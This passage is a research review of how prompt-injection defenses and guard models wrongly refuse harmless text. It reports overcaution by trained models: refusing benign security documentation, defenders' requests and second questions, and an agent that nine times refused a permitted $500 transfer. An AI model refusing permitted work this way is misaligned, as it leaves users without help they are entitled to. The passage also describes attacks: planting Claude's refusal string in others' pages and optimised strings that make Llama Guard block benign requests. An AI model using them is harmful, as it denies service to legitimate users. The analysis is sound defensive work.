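The two training methods in that comparison are StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ uses markers to separate the developer's instructions from outside data. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers, one that ignores an injected instruction and one that obeys it, so that the model learns to prefer the first. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), Li and Zhao, who also worked on the earlier study, tested models trained with these methods. They used 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation that contain words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half of the pieces were about security.

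| Model | Refused, general documentation | Refused, security documentation | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 | 24.6% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 | 36.1% |

The overall percentages say little about normal use, because Li and Zhao picked the 61 samples to expose failures. Their selection rule looks for harmless texts that an untrained model handles and a trained one refuses. The untrained versions of Llama 3 and Mistral refused none of the samples, which is what one would expect of samples chosen that way. (The same results list a third Llama model with refusal rates of 0.6% before training and 0.2% after. One refusal in 61 would already be 1.6%, so these figures must come from a different set of prompts, apparently a separate run of 1,000.)

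Llama 3 with StruQ refused both kinds of documentation about equally often. It rejected a note on how to ignore whitespace differences when comparing files, apparently because of the word "ignore". With SecAlign, the same model accepted an instruction to "override timeout settings" but refused one about bypassing certificate validation in a development environment, which is a normal thing for a programmer to do.

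A single weight per word cannot produce SecAlign's pattern. In the Git example, "override" adds 2.0 wherever it appears, but in SecAlign's pattern a trigger has little effect in general documentation and a large effect among security terms. The network has learned a combination, which is more refined than a word list and produces fewer false positives on this set. But the combination is still a surface feature, and it is common in the everyday language of people who work in security. Selection may exaggerate the contrast, and each column has only about 30 samples, but the difference between 1 in 30 and 14 in 31 is too large to put down to chance.

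Li and Zhao suggest that the same thing happens when a model works as an agent. In one of their examples, Mistral with SecAlign had to check a bank balance and move $500 into savings if there was enough money. It retrieved a balance of $1,247.50, then replied nine times in a row that it could not proceed with financial transactions. They attribute the refusals to the financial terms in the balance message. This is plausible, but it is only one case, and they did not rerun the task without those terms.

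### What network defenders were refused

All of these tests use sentences that researchers wrote or selected. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies and evaluates training data, instead collected 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake. They tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and measured the models' own refusals, without a separate filter.

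In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) searched the requests for eleven words common in attacks, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the others. They refused no requests for log analysis, which needs little attack vocabulary, but refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis.

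The requests without attack words are all the other requests from the competition, and many of them concern different tasks. The method doesn't match the two groups by meaning, although the paper calls them "semantically equivalent". Someone who writes "payload" is more likely to be asking about malware, so the models may be reacting to the subject instead of the word. The ratio therefore shows only a correlation, though a fairly strong one.

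Attack words explain only a small share of the refusals. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of the eleven attack words, and that these requests account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, or about one eighth. This fits another result in the paper, for which Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They measured the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a refused request gets a higher score than an answered one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. A classifier using attack words and statements of authorisation reached 0.572, while one using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning reached 0.827.

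In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, on Scale's website, Campbell (2026) calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data and blames "surface-level lexical cues". The paper's more careful conclusion is that the models react to how close a request is in meaning to harmful material, and that attack words matter because they move a request closer. This shortcut is broader than a list of trigger words, so rewording a request would do less to avoid it.

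Requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the writer was on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers rewrote these requests to leave the authorisation out, the rate fell to 13.7%. Comparing two versions of the same request gives better evidence than comparing different requests, although the one published example of a rewrite changes some other wording too. In an appendix, the researchers present the rewriting as proof that attack words cause refusals, but the instructions were to keep the attack words and remove only the authorisation. The percentages imply that the study's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack words and a statement of authorisation, is based on about ten requests.

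The study's method of counting refusals also produced false positives. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases, including "I can't help", "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a suspicious file may well contain "potentially malicious", so the program could wrongly count it as a refusal. In a check of 200 answers, the program counted 50% as refusals, while human judges counted 35%. The researchers conclude that their rates are upper limits and that the overall pattern still holds. The claim about the pattern is less certain, because these errors would be most common in answers about malware and exploits, which would inflate the 2.72 as well.

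### How far newer guard models have escaped

In September 2026 Lek and colleagues published NotInject results for eight guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table gives the number of false positives among the 113 sentences in each group.

| Guard model | One trigger | Two triggers | Three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.9%) |
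| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.8%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (2.7%) |
| WildGuard | 1 (0.9%) | 1 (0.9%) | 3 (2.7%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 (0.9%) | 4 (3.5%) |
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.8%) | 6 (5.3%) | 12 (10.6%) |

The lower rates don't necessarily show progress over ProtectAI's 53.9%, because the guard models do a different job. Those in the September test mostly look for harmful content such as violence or hate speech, and "ignore the previous email" has no special meaning for that task. The columns can be compared with each other. Granite Guardian's false positives increase with each added trigger, as expected from the log-odds example, and most of the other models show a slight rise at three triggers. However, the groups contain different sentences, and apart from Granite Guardian's, the counts are too small to support firm conclusions.

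A fairer test for these guard models uses harmless prompts with words that sound violent or criminal. XSTest was an early one, and developers of guard models still report results on it. Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a newer, automatically generated set of prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", and kept only those that annotators had marked as harmless. Doing well on XSTest evidently doesn't mean that a guard model has stopped reacting to alarming words. WildGuard had the best XSTest score but flagged 23% of the harmless PHTest prompts. The largest Qwen3Guard flagged 20%, LLaDA-Guard 12%, Llama Guard 3 about 5%, and the smallest Granite Guardian 72%.

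A low false positive rate can also mean that a filter flags very little text, harmful or not. The largest version of ShieldGemma flagged only 2% of the PHTest prompts. But on the tests that include harmful text, its average F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was about 36 out of 100, while the better guard models scored over 80. At the threshold used in the study, it missed much of the harmful text.

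LLaDA-Guard is interesting because it goes back to the ratio behind the word weights and applies it to the whole text. It hides some of the words and estimates how well it could fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

score = ln P(text | unsafe) − ln P(text | safe)

This has the same form as the weight of "ignore", but the model estimates each hidden word from the words around it, so it doesn't treat words as independent. In "make Git ignore the log folder", "ignore" is easy to guess in a harmless text and should add little to the score. If the probabilities were exactly right, the Neyman–Pearson lemma would guarantee that no other test catches more harmful text at the same false-positive rate. The model only estimates them, so the guarantee doesn't apply. To see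 how much the scoring method contributes, Lek and colleagues had the same model give a verdict directly, and its average F1 over five test sets fell from 86 to 79. Those sets don't include NotInject or PHTest, so it is unclear whether the scoring method is what keeps LLaDA-Guard's false positives down.

Guard models that look for injections have a harder task, because the words that trigger them also appear in real attacks. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports false positives on NotInject together with recall on two sets of attacks. LLM Guard flagged 42.8% of the harmless sentences and caught 41% of the attacks in one set and 66% in the other. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 6.5%, but it caught 23% of the first set and none of the second. A plain list of patterns flagged 1.5% and caught 14% of direct injections. Prompt Guard 2's low false positive rate on NotInject may therefore be partly because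 it generally flags less text. This does not hold for every kind of text, since in *LongPIBench* (2026) it flagged between 41% and 95% of harmless inputs on three long-document tasks.

The trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false positives is not fixed. *Utility Under Attack* added a language model as a classifier to its own rule-based filter. The combined filter caught 74% of the direct attacks and 83% of the indirect ones, while the false positive rate on NotInject rose from 1.5% to about 3%. The paper was testing its own design, but the result suggests that a filter can catch most attacks without flagging two fifths of the harmless sentences that share their vocabulary.

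*PIDS-Bench* (September 2026) reports less encouraging results from testing injection detectors on hard benign prompts, which are harmless inputs written or chosen because they resemble attacks. Some of the prompts come from outside sources, and many of those are legitimate discussions of security. For every type of detector in the study, the false-positive rate on the outside prompts stayed well above 10% at any setting that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher. Retraining on hard benign prompts helped much less with the outside prompts than with the researchers' own. In its remaining mistakes, the best detector gave near-certain scores to texts that contained security vocabulary but no instruction to override anything. The researchers think the detectors are reacting to words and structure that appeared with injections in training, but they call this a hypothesis because they did not test it by changing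 the words.

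## Layout, position and encoding

A filter that passes a harmless text can flag the same wording after someone pastes it below another document, saves it in a different file format or adds a long password to it. Many of these errors arise before the filter runs, in the software that extracts plain text from files, standardises the characters, divides the result into tokens or larger pieces, and joins it to other sources.

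### Turning a page into plain text

A web page or document arranges text in two dimensions, but a filter receives a single string, so the extraction software has to choose an order. Suppose a farming family's chore table has two columns, with "Feed | the children" in the first row and "Poison | the rats" in the second. If the software reads down the columns instead of across the rows, it outputs "Feed Poison the children the rats". This string contains "Poison the children", so even a person who saw nothing else might flag it.

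Extraction can also pick up text that visitors to a page never see. To trap spam programs, many websites add a hidden form field with a label such as "Leave this field blank if you are human". In the extracted text, this label appears in the middle of an article as an instruction to a non-human reader, so it resembles a prompt injection. If the service then refused to summarize the article, the user would not know why.

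### Standardising characters

Normalisation means rewriting text into a standard form before checking it. Without normalisation, a blocklist entry for "bomb" misses "BOMB". More generally, altered characters can lower a filter's recall because a language model may still understand text that the filter fails to recognise, as Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) explain in *Broken-Token*.

Developers have good reason to normalise text thoroughly, but every step makes some different strings identical, so harmless text can end up matching a blocked word. For example, a hair salon's booking might read "Bob, ombre", meaning a haircut and a style of colouring. If the filter converts the text to lower case and deletes spaces and punctuation, the booking becomes "bobombre", which contains "bomb". A filter that also converts 8 to b and 0 to o finds the same word in the part number 80M8.

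The number of strings a filter matches grows quickly as it ignores more differences in how a word is written. An exact search for "bomb" matches one string. Ignoring capitals raises this to 16, because each of the four letters can be upper or lower case. If the filter also reads 8 as b and 0 as o, each b and the o have three options and the m has two, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 strings. If it also deletes spaces and punctuation, the number is unlimited, because any number of these characters can appear between the letters.

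Some of these strings are disguised versions of the word, and others come from part numbers or text about hair appointments. After normalisation the filter can't distinguish them, because it has discarded the characters in which they differed. Leaving out a normalisation step makes the filter miss the alterations that step would undo, but including it causes accidental matches. Deleting the spaces also damages the surrounding words, which a trained guard model would need to distinguish a disguised word from harmless text.

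Normalisation rules designed around English cause further trouble in other languages. The Russian word РОТ ("mouth") is written in Cyrillic but looks exactly like the English POT. If a filter replaces look-alike letters with Latin ones, a Russian dentist's notes may seem to mention cannabis. Persian spelling regularly uses an invisible character that keeps neighbouring letters from joining, so a filter that treats invisible characters as a sign of tampering would flag ordinary Persian. One common form of standard Unicode normalisation can also change the meaning of text, for example by turning 10² into 102.

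### Text that looks encoded

Most language models use tokenisers built by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges pairs of characters or fragments that often occur together in a large collection of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while unfamiliar strings break into many short ones.

Zychlinski and Kainan, who work at the software company JFrog, built a filter that divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and flags the text as encoded if the result is too low. In their example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokeniser, or 4.8 characters per token. The same passage in a simple cipher takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for this tokeniser was 2.92 characters per token.

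The test used about 20,000 English prompts and some 100,000 encoded versions of them. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the method classified 99.8% correctly. Even if every error was an unencoded prompt flagged as encoded, the method flagged at most about 1.5% of the unencoded prompts. However, the "obfuscated" class consists of the same prompts after encoding, and most of the source collections hold ordinary questions and instructions. The test therefore measures how well the method detects encoding, and gives little evidence of how well it detects harmful text.

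Web developers routinely embed small images in their code using Base64, which represents binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Source code and logs also contain access keys, file fingerprints and long identifiers. If a service treats encoding as a reason to block, even a filter that recognises such strings perfectly would produce a false positive on each harmless one. Zychlinski and Kainan also propose checking a sliding window, five tokens wide in their example, to catch encoded passages inside normal text. A single access key could then cause a long, otherwise ordinary log to be flagged.

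Chinese and Arabic cause a different problem, because ordinary text in these languages also has few characters per token. If a tokeniser splits the three-character Chinese greeting 你好吗 ("how are you?") into two tokens, the average is 1.5 characters per token, well below the threshold for encoded English. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the measure was much worse at distinguishing text in such languages from encoded text.

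The remedy is to run a second tokeniser, from the older model GPT-2, which covers little besides English. It splits each Chinese character into fragments that aren't valid characters on their own. When the program converts the fragments back to text one at a time, each yields at least one character, so the total is longer than the original. For text in the Latin alphabet, the two lengths are equal. The comparison separates Chinese and Arabic from enciphered English, but it may not help with a less common language that uses Latin letters. Welsh, for instance, could break into short tokens and still pass as "alphanumeric" in the second check, and the filter would then classify it as a cipher.

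### Filters that flag improbable text

Another type of filter measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Researchers developed it to counter attacks in which a program searches for a string that makes a model comply, because early strings of this kind usually looked like gibberish.

The measure is called perplexity. The model reads the text one token at a time and, at each step, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The filter averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

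log-perplexity = −(1/n) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2, given token 1) + … + ln p(token n, given all earlier tokens)]

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000 and the log-perplexity about 6.9. An easily predicted sentence, whose tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, has a log-perplexity of about 1.04 and a perplexity of about 2.8.

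A filter can apply its threshold to the whole text or to short stretches of it, called windows. Suppose a message contains 90 ordinary tokens that average 2.0 on the logarithmic scale, followed by a ten-token access key that averages 6.9. The whole message averages about 2.5, which stays below a threshold of 4. But a ten-token window that contains just the key averages 6.9, so the filter flags the message. It also flags the message if the key is split evenly between two windows, since each averages about 4.5. Windows prevent a long normal text from hiding a short strange one, which helps against attacks but causes false positives for people who paste keys.

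Any text that is hard for the model to predict gets a high score, and random strings are the clearest case. Code has predictable keywords, but the variable names that programmers invent are much less predictable, as are the identifiers that change on each line of an otherwise repetitive log. Misspellings and grammatical errors also raise the score, so the filter may flag people writing in a second language more often. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of many false positives on code, web addresses and mathematics because they are hard to predict. The Gemini researchers set their threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate on a collection of harmless emails, but the rate may differ for emails that contain code.

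Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured a perplexity filter's false positives on ordinary instructions from a public test set. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all those requests passed. This was intended, because the filter was meant to detect only machine-made strings, and it caught practically all of those in the main test. The table shows the share of ordinary instructions it flagged with each model used to calculate perplexity.

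| Model calculating perplexity | Whole prompt | Windows of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The instructions are the same in every row, so the differences come from the models and the thresholds based on them. Jain and colleagues thought losing one in ten harmless requests would be "untenable" and suggested passing flagged text to other defences instead of discarding it. All five models are now old, and newer ones may predict code and foreign languages better.

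The newer problem is that some attack programs produce fluent text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 attacks, some fluent and some less so. For each of six models, they chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions. Whole-prompt perplexity then separated attacks from harmless prompts no better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51. The matching guarantees this kind of result, so the test doesn't measure how common such harmless prompts are in real traffic. But two public datasets contained enough of them to fill the sample.

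Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose looking for a lasting change instead of a high average. At each token, their detector calculates the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many continuations seem about equally likely. It takes the typical entropy in the service's system prompt as its baseline and expresses each later value as a standardised deviation, Z, from that baseline. It then keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

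new total = max(0, old total + Z)

One surprising word raises the running total, but the more predictable words after it bring the total back down. If the entropy stays high, the total keeps growing until it crosses the threshold. This method produces fewer false positives than windowed perplexity, but still many on these deliberately difficult prompts. Judging from the published F1 scores and shares of alarms for Llama 2, the new detector flagged roughly 22% of the harmless prompts, compared with about 42% for the best windowed version. An English question followed by a long passage in another language could presumably cause the same lasting rise as an attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that harmless prompts unlike the baseline could set off the detector, and they recommend checking false-positive rates across languages and subjects.

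### Cutting long text into pieces

Many guard models can process only a limited amount of text at once. Of the detectors trained for *PIDS-Bench*, a 2026 test of injection detectors, one had a maximum of 256 tokens and another 512, about a page of English. A service with a longer document can either check only the beginning or split the document and check each piece.

Dividing a document can separate a sentence from the context that makes it harmless. A company's security handbook might say "Staff must never do any of the following" and then list "Email the customer list to a private address" and "Switch off the alarm before leaving". If the cut falls after the introduction, the second piece consists of direct instructions to leak data and disable an alarm. Overlapping the pieces would help here, but not if the list ran over several pages.

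Checking more pieces also creates more chances for error. If a filter wrongly flags a share p of harmless pieces, and a single flag blocks the document, the probability of blocking a harmless document with n pieces is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

as long as the errors are independent. With a false-positive rate of 1% per piece, a document of 50 pieces has a 39% chance of being blocked. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same documents, because a handbook on network security is suspicious on nearly every page and a cookbook on almost none. The true figure is therefore likely to be lower, but it can still be far above 1%. Something similar may have contributed to the high false-positive rates of Prompt Guard 2 on the long documents in *LongPIBench*.

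### Two harmless questions in one prompt

People often paste an email into a chat and type "Translate this into German" underneath. An attacker who hides an instruction at the end of an email produces very similar text. If most attacks in a training set come after legitimate content, a model can learn to treat whatever comes last as an attack.

Li and colleagues tested this on the models they had used in their study of trigger words. They combined two unrelated exam questions in one prompt, asked for answers to both, and counted an output as a refusal if they could not find a usable answer in it. The table shows refusals on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. StruQ and SecAlign, described earlier, are methods of training a model to resist injections.

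| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no added training | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no added training | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Llama 3 with StruQ correctly answered 60% of the first questions in each pair and 5% of the second. The questions were paired at random from the same collection, so the second ones can't have been hard enough to explain the gap.

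For Llama 3, however, the two questions differed in labelling as well as position. The prompt format placed the first in the user's part of the prompt and the second in a separate section marked as input. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, so a model that ignored a question in the input section was doing roughly what it was trained to do, even though the system prompt asked for both answers. The 90% figure is therefore a joint effect of order and labelling, and the study can't show how much each contributed.

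The Mistral results are better evidence that position matters, because both questions were in the same instruction, one after the other. There was still a gap, of 60 points with StruQ and 88 with SecAlign. The comparison with the untrained models is open to doubt because, according to the paper's appendix, their figures come from prompts with a single question, although the main text describes the set-up differently. Li and colleagues largely resolved this doubt for Mistral by giving the untrained model and the StruQ version the same 173 prompts of five questions each. The untrained model kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onward.

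"Refusal" here includes cases where a model answers the first question and then stops, even if it never explicitly declines the second. The trained models also generally wrote shorter outputs. They may have learned to complete one task and ignore the rest. This is sensible when the rest is an attack, but it leaves a user who asked two honest questions without the second answer, just as an explicit refusal would.

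These results are for main models, and Li and colleagues did not run the position test on separate filters. Guard models can also be sensitive to position. Lek and colleagues found that moving "credit card details" within a sentence reversed a guard model's verdict.

### The same request in a different wrapper

Prompts that combine several sources usually use labels and markers to show where each source begins. Similar labels in a user's own text can cause false positives. For example, a manager might paste the transcript of a customer's conversation with a chatbot and ask for a summary. Each line begins with "User", "Assistant" or "System", the same labels the service uses to separate the parts of a conversation. Because some injections imitate earlier turns, a trained filter may treat these labels as evidence of an attack, regardless of what the customer was asking about.

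*PIDS-Bench* measured the effect of such wrapping by reformatting each of 333 hard benign prompts in three ways: wrapped in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data; surrounded by other text, as if part of a retrieved document; and preceded by a line resembling a system prompt. The table compares false-positive rates on the reformatted prompts with those on the full set of 1,472 hard benign prompts.

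| Detector | Hard benign prompts | Reformatted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3-FT | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 80.4% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 15.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 18.0% | 22.2% |

The researchers trained the first three detectors themselves. The first uses the frequencies of words and word pairs, much like the spam filters in the previous section, and the other two are neural networks.

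The original prompts already discuss security or resemble instructions, so the right-hand column doesn't show how often these detectors would flag a reformatted recipe. The two columns also aren't a strict before-and-after comparison, because the 333 prompts were selected from the larger set and the paper doesn't give their original rates. The larger set mixes prompts from outside sources with prompts the researchers wrote, and some detectors do much worse on one group. ProtectAI's model flags 8% of the outside prompts and 41% of the researchers' own, so reformatting may have made little difference to it if most of the 333 came from the researchers. Llama Guard flags 24% of the outside prompts and 10% of the researchers' own, so its rise may be small only if most of the 333 came from outside sources. The three detectors trained by the researchers originally flagged less than 50% of each group,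 so no mixture of the two groups can explain a rise to around 80%.

The paper also gives DeBERTa-v3-FT's rate for each format: 91.8% with the added line, 79.6% with surrounding text and 71.9% in JSON. The added line is the most debatable case, because a user's message that opens like a system prompt looks like an attempt to pass as the developer. The researchers admit that this format could change the correct label, and nobody checked the labels independently after the reformatting. The rate for JSON is harder to justify, because the wrapper adds no instruction and software normally passes data to a model this way. An agent that receives its search results in JSON would run into this problem constantly.

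The form of a sentence can have a similar effect without any wrapper. *PIDS-Bench* marked the outside prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a…", "imagine you are…" or "run the following script". DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged 59% of these harmless prompts and 25% of the others. The difference also appeared within a single source, at 63% against 38%, so where the prompts came from is unlikely to explain all of it. People who ask a chatbot to act as an interviewer or a travel guide use the same constructions.

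### Text from an unfamiliar field

A filter can also misjudge a legitimate document that looks different from the harmless text it learned from. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes this problem in self-harm detectors. Developers often train these detectors on text that people wrote, such as social media posts, and the detectors perform reasonably well on similar text. In a deployed system, they have to judge text that language models wrote, on any subject. The paper reports that false refusals are then so frequent that the detectors are almost unusable.

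*PIDS-Bench* tested the effect of subject matter with 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks in each of four fields. The harmless texts were medical questions and answers, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, finance questions, and computer code. The table covers the two detectors whose results the paper reports by field.

| Field | TF-IDF: false positives | TF-IDF: recall | DistilBERT: false positives | DistilBERT: recall |
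|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 98.8% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Legal | 25.2% | 96.8% | 25.4% | 99.2% |
| Finance | 1.2% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Code | 0.4% | 91.6% | 2.9% | 43.5% |

Both detectors handled the medical and financial texts well, so an unfamiliar subject doesn't necessarily cause false positives. Code also caused few of them. One would expect more from a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, but these detectors respond to resemblance to known attacks. However, DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks in code.

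The legal texts are the exception, with about one in four flagged. DistilBERT's figure is an average over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Training the same detector twice on the same data could therefore produce one that passes most court documents and another that blocks a large share of them.

The paper doesn't explain why the court cases triggered false positives, but the word-frequency detector's weights are open to inspection and offer a clue. "Disregard", "guidelines" and "directives" count strongly towards an attack, and all three are normal in legal writing. The highest weights, though, belong to very common words such as "and", "the" and "you". Perhaps the attacks in the training data used fuller sentences than the harmless prompts, many of which were short instructions to a chatbot. If so, a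 long and carefully written court judgment would look suspicious partly because it is written in complete sentences.

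## Setting off a filter to block someone else

A person who knows what a filter reacts to can deliberately cause a block in somebody else's service. Suppose a hotel uses a language model to summarise its new guest reviews every night, and a rival posts a review that asks for help with building a bomb. The software puts all the new reviews into one prompt, so the filter flags the whole prompt and the manager gets no summary. This is a denial-of-service attack, because it stops the rightful user from using the system, even though the attacker doesn't steal or change anything.

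The filter in this example arguably worked correctly, since the prompt did contain a request for help with a bomb. But the manager's own request was harmless, and she loses the summary because the service blocks everything that arrives with the flagged text. A more accurate filter might not help her, because the rival can always post something that a good filter should flag.

### Who can write to the input

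The attacker needs a place to put the text. Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists the usual places: form fields that a program copies into its prompt, documents and support tickets that it searches, tool output such as error logs, and group chats with a shared history. Anyone who can file a ticket or edit a wiki page can reach at least one of these.

Setting off a filter to block someone else is easier than an ordinary prompt injection because the filter only has to read the attacker's text. The attacker doesn't have to get the model to follow an instruction and never needs to see the result.

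What the user loses depends on the service. If there is a fallback, the user may only get a weaker model's answer instead of a strong one's. An agent that runs overnight may stop until morning. The most awkward case is a model that checks other people's documents. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated assessment in which a model reads a submitted document or piece of code and decides which checks to run. A supplier could avoid an audit by including something in the submission that stops the model, because none of the checks would then run, and the record can look like a normal completion unless the controlling program treats the stop as an error.

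One flagged item can also block a user repeatedly. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the whole conversation with each new message. If a flagged item enters at message 12, it is also in the input for message 13 and every later message, so the user's questions keep failing even though the attacker acted only once. The same happens to an agent that saves its context for the next run. A planted document in a searchable archive does less harm because it affects only the questions for which the search retrieves it.

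### The refusal test string

Anthropic published a string to make Claude's API refuse, its counterpart to the EICAR and GTUBE test strings. A classifier can cut off Claude's answer partway, leaving the developer's program with a fragment and no refusal message. The string was useful for testing this case because it is otherwise hard to reproduce on demand.

The string also worked in text that the developer hadn't written, and in early 2026 people began to use it against Claude. The blogger Aphyr had been getting a lot of spam from language models, so he put the string on every page of his blog. When he then asked Claude about a page, the chat paused with a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. A reader asked whether the string would also keep Claude away from his code, and Aphyr thought it would.

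In Aphyr's tests, Claude stopped only when the string was inside the HTML element for computer code, and ignored it in the page's header and in ordinary paragraphs. Another reader tried the string on several websites without that element and saw no effect. Aphyr doesn't explain why, but the conversion from web page to plain text may be responsible. Some converters add a backslash before every underscore in ordinary text but copy code unchanged, and the string contained underscores. Caching also complicated the tests, because Claude often used a stored copy of a page instead of fetching it again. Aphyr therefore expected the new string to take a few days to work.

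Planting the string on a page that someone else depends on is different from a site owner using it to turn visitors away from their own pages. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes such a case, though the details deserve some caution because the author is Tom, an AI agent that runs on Claude. According to this account, someone posted the string on Tom's Wikipedia talk page with the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch". Every time a scheduled task fetched the page, the session ended without an error message.

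The logs showed usage policy violations, so the agent's own behaviour looked like the cause. Removing its Wikipedia task didn't help, apparently because the context saved from earlier runs still contained the string. Finding the problem took twelve hours. The agent's operator then added code that replaces the string before it reaches the model, and cleared the saved context.

According to Frichette, the string could also reveal that a service runs on Claude, because no other company's model would react to it. Frichette adds that it has turned up in malware, presumably to stop analysts from examining the program with Claude.

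Frichette reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic has patched this behaviour and the string no longer works. Anthropic's current page on handling refusals does not include a test string. A safer trigger would be a separate setting in the request that only the developer can change. One of Aphyr's readers predicted a similar fix.

### Deliberate false flags on guard models

Anthropic could disable its test string because it knew what the string was. Nobody chose a guard model's triggers or has a complete list of them, so they can't all be disabled the same way. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024) examined how far an attacker could exploit such triggers.

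In Zhang and colleagues' main scenario, the user works with a program that adds a stored template to each request before sending it to the server. An attacker changes the template so that every request carries a short extra string. Zhang and colleagues searched automatically for strings that made a safeguard reject harmless requests but didn't read as harmful requests themselves. They tested the strings on general questions, mathematics, logic, reading comprehension and programming.

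The table shows the share of harmless requests that three versions of Meta's guard model Llama Guard rejected. The attacker in these tests had a full copy of the guard model, which is realistic because anyone can download Llama Guard.

| Guard model | String at the end | String at the start | String at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
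| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |

The strings were about 35 to 55 characters long. Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable. Across the study's seven settings, the average share of rejected requests rose from 76% for the first version to 93% for the third. The attack worked better on short requests than on long ones, probably because the string makes up more of a short text.

Some of these rejections may not be mistakes. The search started from openly harmful requests, and some of the final strings still contain alarming words. A careful human reader might also hesitate over a maths problem that ends in a fragment about violence. The researchers therefore repeated the search with a list of toxic words excluded. Llama Guard 3 still rejected 97.6% of requests with the string at the end and 81.8% with it at a random position, so the attack doesn't depend on the most obvious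 words.

The attack's success depends much more on access to the guard model. When the attacker could only send queries and read the replies, the rejection rate for Llama Guard 3 fell to between 51% and 87%, depending on the position. Strings found with Llama Guard 3 also transferred unevenly to other models, causing 66% of requests to be blocked on Llama Guard 2, 28% on the original Llama Guard and 0.7% on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

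GPT-4o resisted direct attacks too, refusing at most 15.5% of requests, compared with up to 52.7% for the older GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are less sensitive to meaningless text, but GPT-4o is not a reasoning model in the usual sense, because it doesn't work through a problem at length before answering. The comparison with Llama Guard also mixes two mechanisms, because the GPT tests measured the main model's own refusals, not a separate filter's decisions.

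The study tested two existing defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One makes random changes to the text, and the other adds a protective passage. Both reduced the attack's success but made the guard models less accurate. With the protective passage and with one variant of the random changes, recall fell below 30% and the false-positive rate on normal requests rose above 10%, so the defenses themselves would block some legitimate users, which is what the attacker wants.

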